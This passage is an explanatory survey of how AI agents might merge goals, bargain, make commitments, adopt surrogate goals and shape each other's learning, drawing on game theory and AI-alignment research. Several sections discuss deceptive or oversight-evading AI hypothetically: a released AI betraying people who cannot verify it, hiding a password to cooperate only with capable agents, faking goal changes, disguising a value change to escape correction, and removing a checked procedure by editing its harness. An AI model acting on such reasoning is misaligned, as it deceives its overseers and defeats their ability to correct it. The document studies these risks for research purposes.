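Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of its share of the resources. Returns then diminish, meaning each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The joint agent will serve both goals, because the first resources spent on a neglected goal add a lot of utility. But the weights still differ from the shares. If A's goal has weight w, the ratio of A's share to B's is (w/(1 − w))², so a weight of 0.58 gives A about 0.66 of the resources.

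The bargain also changes, because agents with diminishing returns dislike the risk of a fight. A now values a fight only as much as a guaranteed share of 0.29, and B only as much as 0.13. The Nash solution gives A about 0.59. The joint agent would give A this share if A's goal had a weight of 0.547. Equalising the gains in utility would give A about 0.63, so the agents would also have to agree on which rule to use.

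Agents without diminishing returns could pretend to have them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the joint agent can aim for a particular division, though this gives up a little utility.

In a lottery, the joint agent draws a random number once, at the start, and then pursues only A's goal (58% probability) or only B's (42%). A's chance of winning is slightly lower than in a fight, but the winner gets the whole unit instead of four-fifths of it. The losing side would want to undo the result, so it must already have given up the power to do so.

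A fixed split reserves 0.58 of the resources for A's goal and 0.42 for B's. This is easy to check but close to an ordinary treaty. It also wastes resources that are reserved for one goal but suit the other better, unless the joint agent may swap them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Weighted sums are hard to avoid because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It assumes that each individual maximises expected utility, and that the group, here the joint agent, does too. It also assumes a condition that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls ex-ante Pareto, which is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Under these assumptions, the joint agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant.

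*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to an AI that serves many people, and concludes that any other way of combining their preferences can lead to a choice that is bad for all of them. Suppose a joint agent tries to be fair by scoring each outcome by the lower of A's and B's utilities. It can give each of them 0.4 for certain, or toss a coin and give everything to one of them. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. But either result of the toss leaves one of them with nothing and scores 0, so the joint agent chooses the certain 0.4. It would make the same mistake if it scored outcomes by multiplying the two utilities. So although A and B can use the product of their utilities to choose their contract, they shouldn't make it the joint agent's goal.

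The theorem does not determine the weights. Critch points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also efficient, and this corresponds to weights of 1 and 0. The weights have no meaning until the parties fix the scales of their utility functions, because multiplying A's utility function by ten has the same effect as multiplying A's weight by ten.

### When the parties expect different things

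Harsanyi assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Critch proved that if the parties' beliefs differ, an efficient joint agent must give more weight over time to the values of the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe this shift as a way of settling bets.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

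No robot with fixed weights can do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour. Above two thirds Alice always gets all of it, and below one third Bob does. The efficient robot instead chooses the action that maximises

w_A · P_A(h) · E_A[u_A] + w_B · P_B(h) · E_B[u_B],

where w_A and w_B are the starting weights and h is everything the robot has observed so far. P_A(h) is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to those observations, given the robot's actions, and E_A[u_A] is her expected utility according to her own updated beliefs. The terms for Bob work in the same way. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, so she gets the cake.

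When the parties share the same beliefs, P_A(h) and P_B(h) are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. Dai's proposal averaged the parties' beliefs as well as their utility functions. With equal weights, an AI built that way would consider red and green equally likely and cut the cake in half. Alice and Bob would get 20 each, when each could have expected 27.

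Small differences in predictive accuracy can add up. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten observations and Bob gives 0.4, her weight grows to about 58 times his. Bob accepts such a contract because he expects to predict better than Alice. Critch and Russell note that the contract helps only if the parties still honour it after the bets are settled. Two governments that share an AI could back out, whereas parent agents that have shut down cannot. Critch began this work partly to give rival nations an alternative to an arms race.

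The result also requires Alice and Bob to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she should learn from him instead of betting against him. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

### Goals that nobody can write down

All of this assumes that the AIs have utility functions, which present language models do not explicitly contain. A commenter raised this objection to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai. Dai replied that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and train a new system on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If the goals were too entangled with everything else, Dai added, AIs with separable goals might outcompete the rest because they could merge. This prediction about competition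 does not provide a method for separating the goals of any existing model.

Another reply is that agents can negotiate a successor with compromise values without having utility functions. They could agree on its instructions or training, much as people draft a constitution. But without a utility function, neither side can easily work out whether the successor will give it what it was promised.

Gaps in an agent's preferences are less of a problem when the agent is only undecided between options. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, allow for such indecision by representing each individual with a set of utility functions. They extend the Pareto condition to cases where some individuals reserve judgement, and show that weighted sums can still combine the preferences. Somebody still has to find each individual's set of functions.

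### False claims and disputed strength

Each side can gain by lying about its strength. If A convinces B that A would win 70% of the time, the fallbacks become 0.56 and 0.24, and A's share under the Nash solution rises from 0.58 to 0.66. Agents can also lie about their goals. When the deal guarantees each party a share, the Nash solution generally gives less to a party that dislikes risk, so an agent has reason to hide how quickly its returns diminish. Critch lists the incentive to misreport beliefs and fallbacks among the unsolved problems and recommends starting from the economic literature on rules that reward honesty. Inspection would make lying harder, and Dai accepts that AIs would probably have to look inside each other's networks to set the weights.

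Honest agents may also disagree about who is stronger. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a fight and B thinks its own chance is 60%. Fighting then seems worth 0.64 to A and 0.48 to B. Those add up to 1.12, which is more than there is to divide, so no fixed split satisfies both. In this example, such a split exists only if their estimated chances of winning add up to no more than 125%.

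Alexander's essay assumes that superintelligent AIs could both predict who would win a fight. If they can't, they could bet on the outcome by simulating the fight and having the joint agent devote the whole unit to the winner's goal. A would expect 0.8 and B 0.6, so both would prefer this to a real fight. But they would have to trust the simulation, and each would have to reveal its weapons or leave them out of it.

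### Parties that cannot check the deal

Humans might be unable to take part in such deals. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a powerful AI will share resources with people only if doing so gets it more of what it wants. Suppose people have confined such an AI and will release it if they believe it will give them half of everything it goes on to control. Once released, the AI gets half if it keeps its word and everything if it doesn't. If people release an honest AI with probability p and a dishonest one with probability q, the AI does better by being honest only if p/2 > q, or p > 2q, the same condition that decided whether an agent should rewrite its goals or fake the rewrite.

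If people cannot tell an AI that would keep a bargain from one that would break it, they release both equally often, so the AI does better by betraying them. They might think a 50% chance of getting half the universe is worth taking, but the AI has no reason to keep its word if their decision does not depend on what it will actually do. The AI could still cooperate with more capable agents. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in its code, cooperates with agents able to find it and betrays the rest. He also suspects that people who understood an AI well enough to enforce a bargain could instead build one that shared their goals from the start.

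His argument is about an AI far more capable than the people dealing with it, and it is weaker for systems that people can still test and correct. But weak parties may get little even when they can verify a deal. Suppose B has a 1% chance of winning a fight. If the fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, the Nash solution gives B about 11% of them. If it would destroy only a thousandth, B gets about 1%. B's share depends mostly on how much damage a fight would do, which gives weak parties a reason to threaten more damage.

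### Will AIs coordinate better than people?

Dai expects AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai thinks preserving those laws for this purpose would probably be futile, because AIs that can merge would not need them. He also worries that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a competitive advantage, keeping an AI correctable would put its developer at a disadvantage.

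Others point out that a developer can run millions of copies of one model and update them all at once, which nobody can do with people. This supports the case for copies but is less relevant to AIs from rival developers.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) questions whether AIs will be good at coordinating. For now, another AI's code may be no easier to read than a brain scan, and running a copy of that AI to see what it does is difficult for the same reasons that people find it difficult to test an AI safely. Similar training may give AIs similar aims, but humans are even more alike and still fight. Critics of Dai's post added that a program able to copy itself anywhere can break an agreement and hide more easily than a person can. They also argued that AIs may vary more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make them harder to predict.

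Defenders of the assumption reply that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the benefits of coordination and find ways around these obstacles. They may eventually, but this doesn't show that they could by the time their decisions start to matter. Rival developers' AIs would need reliable ways to inspect each other's goals before merging took fewer resources than trading, and those who argue for merging mostly assume that such methods would exist.

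AIs' ability to coordinate could also improve gradually. People might then see power concentrating among cooperating AIs and respond before any of them could merge completely. Law might also survive longer than Dai expects, because even powerful agents often do better by trading under shared rules than by fighting.

But AIs might not need to coordinate especially well to take power from people. One reply to the 2023 post points out that the Spanish conquistadors took over large territories in the Americas while fighting each other.

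## Commitments, threats and surrogate goals

How two agents divide the gains from a deal depends partly on what each can threaten to do if the deal fails, and a threat works only if the other side believes it. An agent can make a threat believable by committing to it, which means binding its own future behaviour in a way others can see. People find this difficult because even after they sign a contract or stake their reputation, they can usually still back out if they accept the consequences. An agent that can rewrite itself could remove its own ability to back out.

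The agent would also have to give up the ability to restore that option, or it could cancel the commitment as easily as it made it. The commitment would therefore be permanent even if it turned out to be a mistake.

### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), with driver A's payoff first.

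| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates the other. B should swerve if A dares, because 1 is better than −9, and dare if A swerves, because 5 is better than 3. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B's best reply is to swerve, so A gets 5 and B gets 1. But if both throw out their steering wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash and each gets −9.

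Suppose an agent always swerves when it sees that the other has committed, and two agents without commitments both swerve. A has to decide whether to commit without knowing whether B is committing too, which B does with probability p. Committing gives A an expected payoff of −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p. Waiting gives it p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Committing is better if p is below one sixth. If each agent commits with probability one sixth, they crash in one game out of 36, and each expects about 2.67, less than the 3 that both would get by always swerving.

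DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example with the same structure. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Checking the other's commitment takes time, so both may make their demands before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents would be under constant pressure to commit early if they chose actions purely by their expected consequences and ignored how the situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat even if the threatener created the problem, and it makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. Each agent therefore gains by committing first, even though both would make better commitments with more time to think.

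Which agent commits first depends on what each knows when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent moves second if it learns of the other's commitment before choosing its own, even if it learns of it only by prediction. Thinking carefully about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses another standard rule for dividing gains. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war. Even a small disagreement could cause such a war. In the earlier example of agents with diminishing returns, the Nash solution gave A about 59% of the resources, and a rule that equalizes gains in utility gave it about 63%. Both agents would prefer either division to a fight,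 but they will fight if A has committed to accepting no less than 63% and B to conceding no more than 59%.

Costly threats are fairly rare among people, partly because bullies acquire a reputation. Kokotajlo doubts that reputation would restrain AIs as well, since they could make drastic commitments by altering their code, and some might be too powerful to retaliate against. The post is a tentative argument about agents that do not yet exist, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

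An agent can discourage excessive demands without committing to reject every one. Suppose A and B are splitting 10 units and get nothing if they disagree. B thinks 5 each is fair, but A demands 6. If B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, A gets slightly less than 5 on average and would have done better to ask for 5. Committing to the demand earlier would not help A. But this removes A's reason to commit first only if A expects to meet agents like B. If A has already committed to demanding 6 because it expected others to yield, both still get nothing about one time in six.

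In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests that agents could also wait, making only partial commitments early and settling the details after they learn more. For example, an agent might bind itself to a general standard of impartiality, or hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. It might also visibly refuse to receive news of the other agent's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. This is risky because the other agent may do the same, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

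*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) went further, claiming that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. This leaves the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

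### Commitments that respond to other commitments

An agent could instead make a commitment that depends on what the other agent commits to, but such commitments need careful wording. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

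They avoid this problem by making each commitment respond to the text of the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. Every pair of permitted advertisements must then determine one pair of prices. The programs that read each other's code in program equilibrium work the same way.

In another of their examples, a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma and each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used earlier, each spouse gets 2 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 1, because the other spouse's flexible lawyer then becomes aggressive too, so it is an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers.

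Kalai and colleagues generalise this to every two-player game with finitely many actions. They construct a set of commitments whose equilibria can produce every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together, by lottery if necessary, as long as each player gets at least the amount the other cannot stop it from getting. Each player may still choose an ordinary action without committing to anything.

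In Chicken, each player can guarantee itself 1 by swerving. The theorem therefore allows payoffs of 5 and 1, 1 and 5, 3 each, and many divisions in between, but does not select one. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, two players who each expect to dare while the other swerves will both turn down a coin toss over who gets to dare, because the toss is worth 3 to each and both expect 5 without it.

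Conditional commitments can also handle some private information, a problem that jointly building a successor left largely unsolved. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, players can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on the others' commitments. They reveal what they know to players who keep to the agreement. If a player departs from it, the others punish that player and reveal nothing to them. A similar theorem holds in this setting, but it also doesn't determine which agreement the players will reach.

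Conditional commitments do not automatically end the race either. An agent could demand 60% and promise to withdraw the demand if the other agent has made an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni notes that the agent may fear the other will exploit this promise by demanding more, and so may prefer an unconditional demand.

### Surrogate goals

Agents that cannot agree on who should yield might still agree to limit the harm if neither does. A surrogate goal does this by giving threateners something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at that research organisation in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

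Suppose B threatens to destroy 10 units of A's supplies unless A hands over 3 units. B would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat.

1. At first, A gives in four times out of five. B carries out the threat the remaining time, so A's expected loss from destruction is 0.2 × 10 = 2.
2. A rewrites its goals so that it minds the destruction of a worthless token exactly as much as the destruction of the 10 units. It shows B the change.
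3. B threatens to destroy the token instead, which would also cost it 1 unit.
4. A still gives in four times out of five. The remaining time B destroys the token, and by A's original goals the loss is zero.

A still hands over 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units on average, so the surrogate goal does not protect it from extortion. B's expected gain is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 with or without the surrogate goal, so B has no reason to stop A from adopting it. B would have a reason to stop A from committing to refuse every threat. A also doesn't have to work out how much B could reasonably demand, as it would if it tried to buy B off with a fixed payment.

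The scheme works only if B sees the change and believes it. If B is convinced 70% of the time and otherwise threatens the supplies, A's expected loss from destruction is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A also has a reason to fake the change, because an agent that only pretended to value the token could refuse every threat to destroy the token and lose nothing. B therefore needs a way to tell a real surrogate goal from a fake one, just as it does when an agent changes its goals to win trust.

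A must also give in exactly as often as before. If A gave in to threats against the token only half the time, B's expected gain from such a threat would fall to 1.0, and B would go back to threatening the supplies. If A gave in nine times out of ten, that gain would rise to 2.6, and B would have more reason to make threats.

Even when everything matches, B is only indifferent between threatening A's supplies and threatening the token. A could break the tie by becoming slightly less willing to give in to threats against its supplies, but this would change the outcome with any threatener that failed to notice the surrogate goal. Alternatively, destroying the token could reduce B's payoff by slightly less. If the reduction is 0.9 instead of 1, B's expected gain rises from 2.20 to 2.22. DiGiovanni generalises this to agents that don't change their goals. They only need a policy of giving in to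 the harmless threat as often as they would to an equally believable real threat that is slightly worse for the threatener to carry out.

Order may matter too. If A decides how hard to bargain after it has arranged for threats to be harmless, but before it cares about the token, it has nothing to lose from a failed negotiation and may demand too much. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

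A safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case. The exception would have to be very narrow, because an AI that wanted to escape correction could describe a different change of values as a surrogate goal.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. Let p be the list of strategies that the agents would otherwise use, and let f be a change to those strategies. In DiGiovanni's formulation, f is a safe Pareto improvement if

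uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P,

where uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff and P is the set of strategy lists under consideration. The change is safe because nobody has to predict which strategies the agents would have used. Agreeing to toss a coin in Chicken is not safe, because it makes an agent worse off if that agent would otherwise have dared while the other swerved.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which they add a third move for B, "concede", to the game of Chicken. Conceding gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0, whatever A does. B would never choose it on its own, because swerving always gives B more. But the total of 8 is higher than any total in ordinary Chicken, so both could gain if A shared its payoff with B.

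The players first agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and bind themselves to act on the result. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A transfers 3 to B, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they both dare and crash or both swerve. With a 5/12 chance of crashing, each player's expected payoff is −2.

| Choices | Chicken | On paper |
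|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **A dares, B swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **A swerves, B dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the game on paper is half the original plus 2.5, so no outcome is worse for either player. The incentives are unchanged, since in both games a player does better by daring only if the other player's chance of daring is below one sixth. The agreement keeps some risk of a crash to preserve these incentives. Without any risk, players could dare safely and would no longer choose as they did before.

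The argument assumes that the players never choose a strictly dominated action, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. It also requires an agreement that binds both players.

Without the extra move, this method fails in Chicken. Three of the four outcomes share the highest possible total of 6, so none of them can improve for one player without getting worse for the other. A rescaling that keeps those three unchanged also keeps the crash at −9. Letting the players destroy some of their own payoff or pay each other does not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with an outsider, similar to insurance, make an improvement possible in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies. In their experiments on randomly generated games, payments between players produced improvements much more often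 than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger.

### When would each agent agree?

A change that benefits everyone may fail because each agent hopes for something better. Oesterheld has pointed out that even if a safe Pareto improvement beats the agents' default strategies, it may not beat every alternative. For instance, a player of Chicken might prefer to throw out its steering wheel, committing itself not to swerve.

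*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents that submit programs able to read each other, and adds a step called renegotiation. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands are incompatible and both programs renegotiate, each proposes less harmful outcomes and they accept one that both proposed. Suppose A and B are bargaining over how much of a successor's values each will determine. A demands half, while B demands 80% and threatens to use a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree not to use the device in any struggle that follows.

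Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and co-authors apply this result to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation.

The assumptions are demanding. Agents must commit independently of each other, make perfectly believable commitments, and know each other's payoffs and possible strategies. Each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Each must also believe that an agent that refuses to renegotiate will not bargain harder against agents that are willing to. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that independent commitment may not be essential, but has not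 yet checked this precisely.

Making failures less harmful may also tempt agents to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. Suppose the players of Chicken agree that if both dare, each will get 1 instead of −9. Daring is now at least as good as swerving, whatever the other player does. If both therefore always dare, each gets 1. Before the agreement, each dared one sixth of the time and expected about 2.67. Although the agreement only raised the payoff from a crash, both players end up worse off because they dare more often.

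An agent may therefore agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't lead the other agent to demand more. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. The weaker one requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. The stronger one requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known in advance that its counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60% either way, but would have demanded 50% had it known the counterpart would not take part, meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

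### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to pay for damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to the two threats equally often.

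The researchers compared a simple prompt with fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, a model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one. The model then decides how to respond in a fresh copy of the conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This prevents it from refusing merely because it knows that burning the money would not hurt anyone. A fourth method used the same three steps with a model specially trained for the rewriting.

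Fine-tuning made models' responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step procedure was close behind, and the simple prompt was much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where models could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed their behaviour by roughly 1–5%. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they didn't.

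Fairly simple methods can produce the right responses in written scenarios, but these results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all well behind the models of late 2026. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, leaving usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The models also had only two possible responses. In practice, a target might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for burning money.

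Oesterheld and colleagues did not include an agent that chose what to threaten, so their experiment did not test whether a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and change its target. The three-step procedure might be easier to verify than a change in a model's weights, because its control code is ordinary software that another agent can read. But an agent that can edit its own harness could remove the procedure after the other agent has checked it.

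In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that it has begun testing whether models make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements later. DiGiovanni, who leads that work, has the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concept, even with substantial background material.

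## How contact with other agents changes an agent

Agents can choose to change, as when they adopt a surrogate goal, but they also change in ways they never decided on, because they learn from the agents they deal with. If agent A knows how agent B learns, A can act so that B learns what suits A. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In groups of agents that write their own memory and instructions, goals and standards can also shift without anyone steering them, which is called value drift.

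### Why simple learners end up defecting

Many learning agents estimate which small change in their behaviour would raise their payoff, make that change, and repeat. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent a naive learner if it does this while treating other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings. In their version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, five numbers determine each agent's behaviour: its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Write θ¹ for A's numbers, θ² for B's, and V¹(θ¹, θ²) for A's expected total payoff, with later rounds discounted. A's naive update is

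θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹,

where ∇₁V¹ is the direction of change in θ¹ that raises V¹ fastest, and δ is the size of the step.

A simplified case shows why this tends to end in mutual defection. Suppose A cooperates with probability r after B has cooperated and with probability s after B has defected, while B cooperates with probability q in every round. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and no discounting, the average payoffs per round are

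A: 1 + 2q − [qr + (1 − q)s]

B: 1 + 2[qr + (1 − q)s] − q.

A treats q as fixed, so it considers only what it loses by cooperating and lowers both r and s. B gains from cooperating more only if r − s is greater than one half, meaning that A rewards cooperation strongly enough. If r and s start at random values between 0 and 1, this condition holds one time in eight. Even when it holds at first, A lowers r for as long as B cooperates, until B has no reason to cooperate either.

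Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners with all five probabilities. The agents averaged 1.02 per round on the payoff scale used here, barely more than the 1 they would get from permanent mutual defection.

### Steering the other agent's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed a different update, known as LOLA after the title of their paper. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one naive learning step, Δθ² = η∇₂V², where η is the size of the opponent's step. It then tries to maximise its own payoff after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). The opponent's step depends on θ¹, so A can work out how a change in its own behaviour would alter what B learns. For small steps, this gives

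θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The term δ∇₁V¹ is the naive update. The last term is how A steers B's learning. In it, ∇₂V¹ measures how A's payoff depends on B's behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how A's behaviour affects the direction in which B learns. Their product is large when A can easily push B towards behaviour that gives A a high payoff.

In the simplified case, raising r or lowering s makes cooperation more attractive to B, and A gains when B cooperates more. The steering term therefore adds 2η(2 − r + s) to the change in r and subtracts the same amount from the change in s. Suppose r, s and q all start at 0.5 and η is 0.25. Naive learning would lower r and s by 0.5 each per unit of step size. With steering, r rises by 0.5 and s falls by 1.5. A moves towards tit-for-tat, becoming more willing to return cooperation and much less willing to forgive defection. Once r − s exceeds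 one half, B's naive learning leads it to cooperate.

When both agents used LOLA in the full game, they earned 1.94 per round, and their final policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. These agents could calculate their gradients exactly. When they had to estimate the gradients from play, the match fell to 66% and the payoff to 1.83.

LOLA as described also needs access to the other agent's parameters, θ², so it is another form of cooperation that depends on transparency. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without this access in the Coin Game. An agent earns one point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose two points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60%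 when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

The next table shows the payoffs when agents with different learning rules played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row agent's payoff first. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 | 1.54, 1.54 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 | 1.86, 1.83 |

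An agent choosing between naive learning and LOLA does better with LOLA, whichever of the two its opponent uses. An agent facing LOLA gains nothing by switching to second-order LOLA, so there was no arms race in this game. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a tournament of the same game against four other learning algorithms. Foerster and colleagues tested whether an opponent could exploit LOLA, but they tried only gradient-based learners and noted that an adversary using other search methods might succeed.

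When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour arrogant, because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same habit: agents act on the assumption that the opponent will respond, and can move away from an equilibrium they had already reached. Two drivers in Chicken make a similar mistake when each counts on the other to swerve. Later methods try to correct this. According to the survey of earlier work in *LOQA* (2024), one combines LOLA with a more cautious rule, and COLA makes the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent.

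### From reciprocity to extortion

A naive learner gets a payoff of 1.46 with a LOLA agent, compared with 1.01 with another naive learner, so it benefits from being steered. The LOLA agent gets more than the naive learner, though, and nothing in its update limits how unequal the division can become, because it tries to raise only its own payoff.

In the simplified case, suppose B has learned to cooperate every time. With η at 0.25, the steering term is now too weak to keep r from falling, and A starts to return less of B's cooperation. A can do this without losing B's cooperation until r − s is close to one half. Suppose A stops at r = 0.6 and s = 0, so that it returns 60% of B's cooperative moves and never cooperates after a defection. B earns 1.2 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so a naive B keeps cooperating. A earns 2.4. If η were above one half, the steering term would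 keep A at full tit-for-tat, and both would earn 2. Whether steering produces reciprocity or extortion can therefore depend on the learning rate A assumes for B. Foerster and colleagues did not test for extortion, and this example leaves out most of what their agents could do.

A learner can protect itself by caring about more than its own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer. The program followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one that kept most of the gains for itself. Participants would have earned the most against either strategy by cooperating in every round. They initially cooperated about 31% of the time. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous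 program but only 33% with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told people in advance that they were playing a computer. People seem to give up money to avoid an unfair deal with someone they think is a person, which would make them harder to extort than a naive learner.

### Which learning rules survive competition

McAvoy and colleagues also asked whether selfish learning would last if learning rules had to compete. Their selfish learner regularly compares its strategy with a slightly altered version and switches if the altered version would earn more. The rival rule, fairness-mediated team learning, mostly accepts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

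One of their games has the same incentives as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with every payoff lowered by 1. Across 100,000 random starting points, pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation about 6% of the time, and most of the other pairs ended in mutual defection. When one player used the fairness rule and the other was still selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating.

This works even if both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are then equal but low, so the fair learner tries to raise the total by cooperating now and then. If the other player takes advantage, their payoffs become unequal and the fair learner adjusts its strategy to even them out. By cooperating conditionally, it can make cooperation the selfish player's best reply, much as a LOLA agent does. But it needs to know only both players' payoffs, not the opponent's parameters or learning rule. The learner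 needs both aims: one that pursued only a higher total usually became an unconditional cooperator and was exploited by the selfish player, while one that pursued only equality ended up with payoffs that were equal but low.

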